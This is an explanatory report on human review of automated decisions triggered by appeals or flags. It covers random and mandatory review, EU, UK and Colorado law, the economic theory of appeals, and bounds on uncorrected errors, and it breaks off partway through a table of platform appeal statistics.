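# Human review of AI decisions only on request: what appeals and flags catch and what they miss

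## How review on request works, and the two alternatives

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that staff once made, such as whether a post stays online, a claimant gets a benefit or an applicant gets a loan. The software can be a machine-learning model or a list of fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU institutions, covers both.

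AI systems often decide far more cases than an organisation's staff could read, so many organisations use review on request, in which a human looks at a decision only after an appeal or a flag. An appeal is a request from the person affected by a decision for someone to look at it again. A flag is a report by anyone that a decision, or a failure to act, looks wrong. One main alternative is random-sample review, in which humans check randomly chosen decisions whether or not anyone complained. The other is mandatory review, in which a human must look at every decision of a given kind before or soon after it takes effect.

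Review on request is attractive to whoever pays the reviewers because reviewers spend their time on decisions that someone has a reason to doubt, and the person who complains often knows facts that the software lacked. But the wronged person has to start the process, and much can go wrong before a reviewer sees the case.

### From decision to correction

In an invented case, a woman sells used bicycle parts through an online marketplace. The marketplace's fraud software suspends her account because her listings resemble those of a ring dealing in stolen goods. She and the thieves happen to photograph their goods on the same kind of grey mat. Seven more things have to happen before the marketplace has fully corrected the mistake, and the case can end at any of them.

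She first has to find out about the decision. An email about a suspension can land in a spam folder. If the software had pushed her listings to the bottom of the search results instead of suspending her, she might have noticed only that sales were slow that month. The EDPS points out that people do not always know that an automated system has made a decision about them. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses Australian administrative law, the rules under which citizens challenge government decisions, as a model for appeals against algorithms. Best practice under that law is to warn people that an adverse decision is likely, so that they can respond first, and then to notify them of the decision and tell them how to start a review.

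Then she has to understand that the decision may be wrong. A message about "prohibited items" gives her little to argue with, and she may conclude that she broke a rule she had never read. Lyons and colleagues describe a real case like this from Houston, where the school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and end some of their contracts. The company behind it kept its source code and method secret. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that without this information nobody could meaningfully challenge a dismissal.

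A seller who suspects a mistake still has to ask for a review, which takes time she could spend opening a shop on a rival site. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which 230 had appealed against a removal and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply.

Next, the marketplace must accept the request for review. Deadlines and forms stop some people at this step, and a badly built site may put its appeal form behind the login that the suspension has blocked. Government appeals have formal rules about which requests can proceed. Under Australian law, a person needs "standing" (for example, the decision must have affected them), and a tribunal can review only the decisions that legislation allows it to review.

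Even when a request for review is accepted, a person may not look at the case. The marketplace could run it through software again, and Lyons and colleagues ask whether a second algorithm would return the same answer as the first. A person who does open the file may see only a fraud score and a button. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained individual with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That individual must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The later evidence on mandatory review bears on how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

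Whether the decision is then reversed depends on the reviewer's powers as well as their judgement. In Australia, a merits review body can replace the decision with a new one. A court conducting judicial review can examine only whether the process was lawful, and if it was not, sends the matter back to the original decision-maker. A reversal can also be mistaken. For example, a persuasive thief might get an account restored, so the number of reversals only approximates the number of errors.

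Suppose the reviewer restores the seller's account. The software still treats a grey mat as a sign of theft and could suspend other sellers for the same reason. To correct the system, somebody must also record why the decision was wrong, connect it with similar cases and change the rule or the model. In its *Human review* guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. Such a log makes it possible to identify the problem with the mat, but it contains only the cases that reached a reviewer. Lyons and colleagues warn that reviewing individual decisions may leave systemic faults hidden, such as a bias that results in discrimination. They think an audit programme may be better suited to finding these faults, and they note that Australia has an ombudsman who can investigate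 patterns that no single complaint would reveal.

Losses at these steps compound. If four in five wrongly suspended sellers got through each of the six steps from notice to reversal, only about 26% would get their accounts back (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A manager who inspected any one step would find that it worked for most people.

### What starts the human look

The three designs differ in what sends a case to a person: a complaint under review on request, chance under random-sample review, and the type of decision under mandatory review. The choice also affects when review happens. The EDPS regards oversight as potentially most consequential while a person can still intervene before the system's output takes effect. Review on request normally starts later, when the account has already been disabled or the payment stopped.

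Random sampling mainly measures how often the system is wrong, whereas an appeal is meant to correct a single decision. Sampling corrects only the errors that happen to be drawn, which are a tiny share of the total when the sample is small. The reliability of the measured error rate depends heavily on how the sample is designed. In its guidance on testing AI systems for accuracy and bias, the ICO expects organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the error they will tolerate.

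Under mandatory review, no case depends on a complaint or on luck, which makes it seem the safest of the three, but reviewers may accept the machine's answer too readily. The EDPS describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that are human in form only. One of its examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool.

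Some designers add another route, in which the software itself passes difficult cases to a person. This is a sensible addition to the other three routes but a poor substitute for them. The EDPS observes that these systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless someone has built in a way to hand the case over. The fraud software, for example, had high confidence in its decision about the grey mat, so it probably would not have passed that case to a person.

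An organisation can combine triggers. The marketplace could have staff confirm every permanent ban, review a sample of temporary suspensions each month, and hear appeals against both.

### Four measures, and why a high reversal rate can mislead

Four measures describe how far any such arrangement reaches. They use the term "adverse decision", meaning a decision that refuses, removes or restricts something a person wants.

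Suppose the marketplace runs its software over 100,000 accounts in a month. It suspends 1,000 of them, 200 by mistake. Of the 99,000 it leaves alone, 300 belong to fraudsters. Fifty suspended sellers appeal, and reviewers reinstate 40 of them, all honest. Nobody flags any of the 300 fraudsters.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all decisions that a human looks at | 50 of 100,000, or 0.05% |
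| Request rate | Share of adverse decisions that people appeal | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Reversal rate | Share of appeals that change the decision | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Capture rate | Share of all wrong decisions put right because someone asked | 40 of 500, or 8% |

Only 20% of the suspensions were wrong, but reviewers reversed 80% of those that were appealed, because the sellers who appealed were mostly those with a good case. The reversal rate therefore overstates how often the software is wrong. It also doesn't show that the appeals process works, since 460 of the 500 mistaken suspensions stayed in place.

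The marketplace could not discover this from its own appeal records. If 800 of the suspensions had been mistakes instead of 200, the same 50 people might have appealed and the same 40 might have won. The log would then be identical, even though appeals would have repaired 5% of the wrongful suspensions instead of 20%. An organisation can work out its coverage, request rate and reversal rate by counting files. To work out its capture rate, it also needs the total number of wrong decisions, including those nobody challenged. An appeal log doesn't contain that number, though theory can sometimes put bounds on it. If the reviewers had checked 50 suspensions at random rather than reviewing appeals, they would have expected to find about ten mistakes. That is far fewer than the 40 they repaired through appeals, but it would have given them a rough estimate that a fifth of all suspensions were wrong.

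Low reversal rates are just as hard to interpret. If a platform upholds 95% of appealed decisions, its software may be accurate, its reviewers may approve whatever the software decided, or its appeals process may be so tiresome that people with good cases give up while habitual complainers persist.

### Errors with someone to complain, and errors without

In the example, 200 of the 500 mistakes are wrongful refusals of honest sellers, meaning adverse decisions that the rules and facts do not justify. The other 300 are wrongful approvals of fraudsters, meaning favourable decisions, or failures to act, that the rules and facts do not justify. Appeals correct 20% of the wrongful refusals and none of the wrongful approvals.

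Appeals are better at catching wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, and almost no improvement to the appeal form would change that. Someone who is refused has a reason to object, but a fraudster whom the software has overlooked does not. A wrongful approval reaches a reviewer only if a third party notices the harm, connects it with a decision and has somewhere to flag it. The buyer of a stolen wheel or the target of an abusive post can sometimes do this. But when a benefits agency pays someone who does not qualify, the loss is spread so widely that no individual taxpayer can see it.

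This distinction has exceptions. Some wrongful refusals also draw no complaint, because the person never learns that a decision was made. A job applicant whom software wrongly ranks 400th hears nothing, just like one who lost to better candidates. Some wrongful approvals do eventually give someone a reason to complain, as when an agency discovers an overpayment years later and demands the money back.

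This matters to anyone who tunes a system on its appeal record. Suppose the marketplace's managers want to reduce successful appeals. They could make the software more accurate, or they could suspend fewer people of every sort, including thieves. Either change would improve the appeal record, so the managers would need another source of information to find out whether fraud had grown.

### What the law requires in December 2026

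Legislators have mostly made human review depend on a request. The table lists seven provisions that govern automated decisions or the systems behind them, and one older set of rules that relies on random samples.

| Rule | Trigger | Main requirement, in outline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22(3) | Request | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest, for certain solely automated decisions with serious effects | In force; an amendment to Article 22 is under negotiation |
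| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Request | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest | Data protection provisions in force |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 20 | Request, by appeal or after a flag | A free complaints system on online platforms, with outcomes that do not rest solely on automated means | In force; most small firms exempt |
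| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mandatory for some biometric identification | High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight; for some biometric matches, two people must confirm before anyone acts | Original deadline August 2026; the Council approved changes to the Act in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None of the three | An explanation, on request, of the part a high-risk system played in a decision | Tied to the same high-risk rules |
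| EU Platform Work Directive | Mandatory and request | A human must take decisions to suspend or close a worker's account; workers can also ask for a review | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Request | Notice, correction of data and human review after an adverse outcome | Enacted; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US quality-control rules for food assistance (SNAP) | Random sample | States check random samples of cases, refusals included | In force |

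Unusually, the DSA lets people complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, using the same system as people whose posts it takes down. A wrongful approval can therefore reach a human reviewer, but only if a person flagged the post first.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so organisations can avoid it by giving a person a real part in every decision. The right to ask for human intervention then no longer applies either. California's new privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, give organisations a similar option. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, with no reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. A business that uses such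 technology must generally offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In both places, an organisation can avoid the request-based duty by adopting something like mandatory review. How well this serves the people affected depends on whether the reviewer does more than approve the system's output.

The proposed amendment to Article 22, on when an organisation may fully automate a decision, is part of the "digital omnibus", a package the European Commission put forward in November 2025 to simplify EU technology law. One existing ground for full automation is that the decision is necessary for a contract. The Commission wanted to clarify that a decision can meet this test even if a human could also have taken it, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, reproduces the wording.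 EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the change to the article's structure appeared to have been dropped from the Council's text. Governments agreed their common position on 21 October, the date of the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announcement. Talks on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had also agreed a position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

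Changes to the AI Act have moved faster. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in March that the EU had split the AI Act proposals from the rest of the omnibus because it needed to extend those deadlines quickly. The Council gave its final approval in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets a person oversee and override the system, but it doesn't require a person to look at each decision. Article 86 would have helped the bicycle seller understand what had happened if it had covered her case, but it gives nobody a right to a second decision.

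Colorado's law sets out the steps of an appeal in more detail than most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, and that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law covers decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exceptions for some insurers and health-care bodies. An organisation that uses software to materially influence such a decision has thirty days from an adverse outcome to send the person a plain-language description of the decision, the software's role and their rights. The person can then ask the organisation to correct false data, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and to provide human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

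The statute does not define that phrase, so a company might refuse a request on the ground that a proper review would cost too much. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt rules on the point, and they were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked then for at least twelve months' grace after the rules were published, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The state had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

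The Colorado law grants a right to review only after an adverse outcome, so a wrongful approval never triggers it. The law also exempts content moderation and fraud prevention, so the bicycle seller would have no claim. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the organisation sixty days to fix a violation. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and these grace periods. The law does not require organisations to publish how many people asked for a review or how many of them won, so the request and reversal rates may stay private even though an organisation can calculate both from its own files.

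## What theory says about errors that nobody appeals

Long before AI made many decisions, political scientists and economists argued for reviewing decisions only when someone complains. They were writing about agencies and courts, so parts of their argument apply poorly to software.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for the US Congress to oversee federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies at work and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups tools such as access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and relies on them to report problems. Review on request is fire alarm oversight. Random-sample review is a kind of police patrol, and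 so is mandatory review, which covers every decision.

Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Magazinnik summarises the argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, an MIT lecture course: members of Congress want to be re-elected, alarms point them to the problems their constituents care about, and interest groups do the watching for them. On this view, Congress had not neglected its oversight duty just because it seldom patrolled.

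That explains why an overseer would be content to rely on alarms. It is weaker evidence that alarms find most errors, because a mistake that no voter notices does a politician no harm. A company that judges its software by the number of complaints is in much the same position.

Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call the people who raise alarms "sentinels" and warn that whether they raise one depends on their own interests. Students complain to a professor when a teaching assistant gives them a surprisingly low grade, but not when the grade is surprisingly high. Cameron and Gordon also describe a "boy who cried wolf" problem, drawn from research on US appeals courts. A judge who dissents from a ruling can alert the Supreme Court that something is wrong, but if the judge dissents over every marginal point, the Supreme Court may start to ignore the signal.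 Reviewers at a platform that receives thousands of hopeless appeals could easily start to ignore appeals too.

Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) formally models an official who decides whether a client gets a benefit. The client knows the right answer, but the official's manager can learn it only by paying for an investigation. Complaints never lead the manager to clients who wrongly get the benefit, but the paper focuses more on how complaints affect the official, who can avoid them by saying yes. One of its examples is a press report that US tax auditors had become timid after Congress increased its oversight of the tax service.

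In the model, if officials fear complaints enough, the manager does best by ignoring some legitimate complaints and investigating more of the cases that drew no complaint than would otherwise be worthwhile. This makes refusing a client less risky for the official, relative to approving. The lesson also applies to software decisions, because the people who set the software's thresholds have careers to protect. The model also gives a reason to check some approvals that nobody has questioned.

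### Shavell's model of appeals

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why legal systems spend money on appeals instead of better trials. Better trials cost more in every case, while an appeals court sits only when a losing party asks it to, and losing parties have information about whether the trial court made a mistake. Appeals can therefore reduce errors cheaply, provided that most people who appeal have a real grievance.

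In the model, the cost of appealing does the sorting. Let W be the amount that a wronged person can expect to gain from an appeal, N the amount that a correctly refused person can expect to gain, and c the cost of appealing. W is larger than N as long as reviewers are more likely to reverse a mistake than a correct decision. Everyone who was wronged will appeal, and nobody else will, if

W > c > N

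Suppose an account on the bicycle seller's marketplace is worth $500 to its owner. Reviewers reinstate 80% of the honest sellers who appeal and, by mistake, 10% of the fraudsters. An honest seller can expect to gain $400 from an appeal (80% of $500), and a fraudster $50. If an appeal takes $100 worth of time and trouble, honest sellers will appeal and fraudsters won't. The reviewers then read only the files of wrongly suspended sellers, and they reverse 80% of those suspensions.

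If appealing costs too little or too much to separate honest sellers from fraudsters, the marketplace can change the cost. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, points out that a suitable fee or subsidy always restores the separation. If an appeal cost $10, fraudsters would appeal too, but a $90 fee would deter them. If it cost $450, nobody would appeal, but a $200 subsidy would bring back the honest sellers.

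Edward Schwartz (not McCubbins's co-author) argued in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995) that the sorting would undo itself. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge can grant every appeal without reading it, but then people with no case also have a reason to appeal. Shavell answered in the *Reply* that appeals judges decide on what happened at trial and do not treat the fact of an appeal as evidence. Teachers of civil procedure agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite that fact as a reason.

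This reply depends a good deal on the professional habits of judges. A contractor with a long queue of account appeals may not share those habits, and if most appeals are justified, the contractor will be tempted to grant the rest without checking them.

The argument's assumption about the cost of accuracy also fits AI less well than courts. A more accurate trial costs more every time, whereas a more accurate model may cost its owner a great deal once and very little per decision after that. Spending on accuracy is therefore a stronger alternative to appeals for software than for courts. Appeals keep their advantage when the mistake comes from a fact the software could not have known, such as the seller having bought her grey mat at the same shop as the thieves.

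The model also implies that a state with a good appeals court should spend less on making its trials accurate, since appeals will catch some of the mistakes. An organisation that followed this advice could end up with more mistakes, few of them corrected, if most of the people it wronged did not appeal.

### What breaks the sorting

The sorting worked in the marketplace because every suspended seller knew about the suspension, knew whether they deserved it, had $500 at stake and faced the same $100 cost. The sorting can fail if any one of these conditions is missing.

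A seller who gets no notice can't appeal at any price.

Suppose other sellers get a notice so vague that they cannot tell whether they broke a rule, and they know only that a fifth of suspensions are mistakes. Honest or not, each of them expects an appeal to be worth $120 (a fifth of $400 plus four-fifths of $50). They all appeal if it costs $100, and none of them do if it costs $150. Either way, the reviewers learn nothing from who appeals. The Houston teachers, whose employer scored them with a secret formula, were in roughly this position.

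A $100 appeal cost separates honest sellers from fraudsters only when the account is worth between $125 and $1,000. Below $125, even an honest seller loses money on average by appealing. Above $1,000, a fraudster's 10% chance of success is worth more than the appeal costs. The lower limit is a serious weakness for systems that make many small decisions. If a faulty rule took $50 from each of a million people, they would lose $50 million in total, and in the model none of them would appeal.

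The cost of appealing also differs between people. An honest seller who has to hire a translator and miss two days of work may lose $450 to pursue an expected $400. A professional fraudster with a saved template may spend $10 to pursue an expected $50. The fraudster then appeals and the seller doesn't, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Surveys and tax records give a better idea of who appeals in practice.

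Court records suggest that whether litigants appeal depends only loosely on whether they were wronged. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2009) reports that litigants in the United States bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three quarters fail, compared with a fifth in the marketplace example. Appellants do not pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they tend to appeal too often. Some appeals may also fail because appeals courts are reluctant to overrule a trial judge. The failure rate can reveal unwarranted appeals, but it does not count the wronged litigants who gave up.

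Shavell proposes letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a short preliminary review, in which the court decides whether the case deserves a full hearing. In the paper's numerical example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a short review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The short review reveals whether the chance of a reversal is 10% or 90%. With these figures, an appellant who puts the chance of success below about 23% should drop the case. One who puts it between 23% and 69% should ask for the short review, and anyone more confident should go straight to a full appeal.

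A cheap preliminary review would suit many automated systems, and Shavell expects it to draw in some litigants who now find appeals too expensive. But people would still have to judge their own chances, and a wronged person who mistakenly thinks she has only a 10% chance of winning will not appeal.

### How many errors silence can hide

People who did not appeal may or may not have been wronged, so an appeal record can only set limits on the number of errors. Let D be the number of adverse decisions, F the number of those that were wrong, A the number of appeals, and R the number of appeals that led to a reversal.

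Every decision then belongs in one of three piles: R reversals, A − R rejected appeals, and D − A decisions that nobody appealed. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, there were at least R mistakes. If reviewers were right to reject the other appeals, that pile contains no mistakes. The unappealed pile could contain anything from none to D − A. So

R ≤ F ≤ R + (D − A)

and the upper limit is the same as D − (A − R), meaning all the decisions except those that a reviewer rightly upheld.

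Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, receives 100,000 appeals and reverses 47,000 removals. Between 47,000 and 947,000 of the removals (4.7% to 94.7%) were wrong, depending on how many of the 900,000 unappealed removals were wrong.

| Assumption about the 900,000 unappealed removals | Wrong removals in total | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| None was wrong, because everyone with a good case appealed | 47,000 | 4.7% |
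| They were wrong as often as the appealed ones (47%) | 470,000 | 47% |
| All were wrong | 947,000 | 94.7% |

The last row is implausible for a real platform, but the appeal record doesn't rule it out. The middle row gives a more useful upper limit. If people who appeal are at least as likely to have been wronged as people who don't, which is a mild version of Shavell's claim, then at most 47% of the removals were wrong. That assumption fails if the worst mistakes fall on people who got no notice or lacked the means to appeal. Even when it holds, the range from 4.7% to 47% is too wide for most purposes.

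The gap between the two limits is D − A, the number of unappealed decisions. Better reviewers would make the limits more trustworthy but would not bring them closer together. Only more appeals can do that. Nine in ten of the people whose posts came down would have to appeal to narrow the range to ten percentage points. The range is even wider for the marketplace with 1,000 suspensions, 50 appeals and 40 reversals. Its record is consistent with anything from 40 to 990 mistakes, and the true number in the example was 200.

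Both limits also depend on how accurate the reviewers are. If a tenth of the 47,000 reversals went to people who had broken the rules, both limits fall by 4,700. If a tenth of the 53,000 rejections were wrong, both rise by 5,300.

### Testing a platform against its own target

The lower limit can still be useful by itself. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, use it in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) to check whether a platform has met its own accuracy target. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no platform data. The check requires the platform to declare an error budget in advance, meaning a share of wrong removals it will not exceed.

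Suppose the error budget is 3%, or 30,000 of the 1,000,000 removals. The platform has itself reversed 47,000, or 4.7%, so it exceeded the budget. To claim otherwise, it would have to argue that at least 17,000 of those reversals, or 36.2%, were acts of goodwill or reviewers' mistakes.

In general, the platform has missed its target if (1 − ε)R/D is greater than b, where b is the error budget and ε is the share of reversals that did not correct a real error. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing the break-even value of ε, here 36.2%, so that readers can judge whether that large a share of the reversals could have been mistaken.

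Appeal data can establish a minimum number of errors even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. If their appeals uncover 47,000 real errors, there were at least 47,000 errors. The usual objection, that appellants are unrepresentative, only rules out using the data to estimate errors across all decisions. Each error also counts towards the minimum as soon as it is found, so nobody has to wait until the last appeal comes in. A platform on course for 47,000 reversals will pass the 30,000 mark when about 64% of them have arrived, and one on course for 150,000 will pass it at 20%.

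The counts must cover the same set of removals. If the 47,000 includes reversals of removals from an earlier month, or posts that engineers restored in bulk after a software fault, it no longer measures errors among these 1,000,000 removals. Agarwal and colleagues think such a mismatch is the most likely explanation when the check finds a problem, and that investigators should rule it out before they blame the moderation.

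#### Reversals based on new evidence

A reversal counts in the check only if the reviewer applied the same rules to the same evidence. When the bicycle seller sends in receipts for her wheels and a reviewer restores her account, Agarwal and colleagues treat that as a new decision, because the original may have been reasonable given the evidence the software had. Reversals also don't count if a platform restores posts whenever its reviewers are in doubt but uses a stricter standard for its accuracy target.

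This is sensible if the aim is to test whether the software applied the platform's policy correctly. However, the check discards every successful appeal in which the person affected supplied facts the software lacked. The seller was honest, so on the facts her suspension was a wrongful refusal, regardless of what information the software had. An organisation that wants to know how often it harms people should count these cases separately. The separate count matters most for appeals where new evidence is common, such as a disability claim with a new doctor's letter.

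#### Why a clean result proves nothing

If the platform had reversed only 20,000 removals, or 2%, the check would have found nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be 2%, 20% or higher, because nobody has reviewed the removals that weren't appealed. In some cases the check cannot find a problem. For example, if a platform allows appeals against only 2% of its removals, reversals can't reach a 3% error budget, even if every removal was a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such cases as "uninformative" and to set the threshold for that label before anyone looks at the data.

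A platform can also make its error figures look better by granting fewer appeals. Suppose it tells its reviewers to be stricter, and they reverse 29,000 removals instead of 47,000. The conceded error rate drops to 2.9%, just inside the budget, but 18,000 more people are left with a removal that reviewers would previously have reversed. The upper limit on errors also falls, from 947,000 to 929,000, because its formula counts every rejected appeal as a correct decision.

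Something similar can happen without bad faith. If the people who trained the software misread a rule, and the appeal reviewers learned the rule from the same manual, the reviewers will uphold the mistaken removals. Appeals then do not reveal the most widespread errors.

#### Why adding an audit doesn't rescue the check

Agarwal and colleagues first tried to fix this by comparing the reversals with a random audit, but this version doesn't work. Suppose auditors review a sample and conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that no more than 60,000 of the removals were wrong. An alarm would then go off whenever reversals exceeded 60,000.

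Genuine reversals cannot outnumber true errors, so they can exceed the audit's upper limit only if that limit is below the true number of errors. A limit with 97.5% confidence is too low at most 2.5% of the time. If moderation errors double, a sound audit will find more of them and its upper limit will rise, so the alarm will not go off. When the alarm does go off, it points to a faulty audit or mismatched records. To learn about the quality of moderation, the platform should compare the error rate found by the audit with its target.

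#### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't easily run even the basic check on a European platform. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish accuracy indicators for automated moderation and explain how they calculated them. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so outsiders may have no target to check the reversals against.

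The law also does not define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of removals not overturned on appeal, and with 47,000 reversals it would report an accuracy of 95.3%. Comparing that figure with the number of reversals would be pointless, since the platform calculated one from the other. The platform could also raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish an error budget in advance, along with the number of reversals. They concede that a platform might choose a budget so generous that it could never exceed it, so they would require the published budget to match the target that managers use internally.

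#### A similar check for posts left up

Flags allow a similar calculation for wrongful approvals. Here the target is for recall, the share of all rule-breaking posts that the platform's systems remove. Suppose the systems remove 1,000,000 posts and leave up another 140,000 that the platform takes down after users report them. Even if all the systems' removals were correct, they caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 rule-breaking posts, or 87.7%. A platform that had promised 95% would have missed its target, even if users reported only a small fraction of the rule-breaking posts left up.

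This calculation is easier to get wrong than the one for removals. If a separate team removed another 2,000,000 rule-breaking posts of the same kind and the analyst left them out, the analyst would report a recall of 87.7% when the true figure could be as high as 95.5%.

### Why nobody can scale up from the appeals

Reviewers found mistakes in 47% of the appealed removals, but that rate can't be applied to all removals to narrow the range of 4.7% to 94.7%. Agarwal and colleagues cite two earlier works that explain why, one from medical statistics and one from machine learning.

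Begg and Greenes (1983) studied diagnostic tests when doctors verify only some of the results. In an invented example, a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. The test is positive for 80 of the ill people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors perform a biopsy on all 170 people with a positive result but on only one in ten of the 830 with a negative result. Among those with a negative result, the biopsies identify 2 of the 20 ill people the test missed. Based on the biopsies alone, the test appears to have caught 80 of 82 ill people, or 98%, but it actually caught 80 of 100, or 80%.

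The clinic can correct this by counting each biopsied person with a negative result ten times, which turns the 2 missed cases back into 20. This works because the doctors chose one in ten of the negatives without using any other information about who was ill. If the patients with the worst symptoms had volunteered for the biopsies instead, multiplying by ten would have greatly overestimated the number of missed cases. People who appeal select themselves as these volunteers would, and nobody knows what number to multiply the errors they reveal by.

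Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called a related problem in bail decisions "selective labels". If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. Statisticians can compare the defendant with released people whose records look the same, but the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that no dataset records. Appeals have the same difficulty. A platform may have the same information about two removed photographs, but one user may appeal because she knows she took hers herself.

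Lakkaraju and colleagues partly addressed the problem of missing outcomes by using differences between judges. Lenient judges release more people, so more outcomes can be observed. A platform has no obvious equivalent of a lenient judge, because users decide whether to appeal.

### Why capture–recapture fails too

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If they later catch another 100 and 20 of those have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the pond holds about 500 fish. The method looks promising for moderation errors, with appeals as one catch and an audit as the other. The overlap between the two could be used to estimate how many errors both had missed.

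The capture-recapture method assumes that appeals and audits find errors independently and that every error is equally easy to find. But users are more likely to appeal an absurd error, such as the removal of a cake photograph that the software misclassified as a weapon, and auditors are also more likely to recognize it. This makes the overlap between the two sets of errors too large, so the method underestimates the total.

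Suppose 200,000 of the platform's 1,000,000 removals were wrong, 50,000 of them obviously and 150,000 subtly. Appeals corrected 40,000 of the obvious errors and 7,000 of the subtle ones, for a total of 47,000. Auditors then check a random 2% of all removals. Their sample contains about 1,000 obvious errors and 3,000 subtle ones, and they spot 900 of each. Appeals would already have corrected about 762 of those 1,800 errors, nearly all of them obvious. The estimated total number of errors is 47,000 × 1,800 ÷ 762, or about 111,000, which is little more than half the true number.

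Chance also makes the estimate less reliable. If the auditors checked 1,000 removals instead of 20,000, the expected overlap would be about 38 cases, and a few more or fewer would change the estimate by tens of thousands. Agarwal and colleagues consider the method "unstable to the point of uselessness" for this purpose.

Better auditors would solve the problem, but they would also make capture–recapture unnecessary. If they recognised every error in their 2% sample, including the subtle ones, they would find about 4,000. Appeals would have corrected about 940 of those, and capture–recapture would give the correct total of 200,000. But the platform could get the same total without using appeals, by multiplying 4,000 by 50.

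## Appeals and user reports on online platforms

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presented the almost 50 million reversals as a gain for users' rights. They were a gain for the people who got their posts or accounts back, but the announcement did not give the number of decisions that people could have appealed.

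### The missing denominator

Platforms published their first reports in a common EU format in February 2026, covering July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, extracted from them the number of times eight large social media platforms had enforced their terms on their own initiative, for example by removing a post, making it less visible or suspending an account. These actions add up to about 794 million in six months, nearly five times the number of decisions users appealed on all platforms in two years.

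Maynard's blog analysis, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, collects the number of complaints from the same reports. Dividing one set of figures by the other gives rough request and reversal rates for five platforms, with Meta's two combined.

| Platform | Own-initiative actions | Complaints | Request rate | Reversal rate | Share of all actions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0% | 46.2% | 2.8% |
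| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 15.3 million | 6.7% | 36% | 2.4% |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 30.0 million | 7.0 million | 23% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
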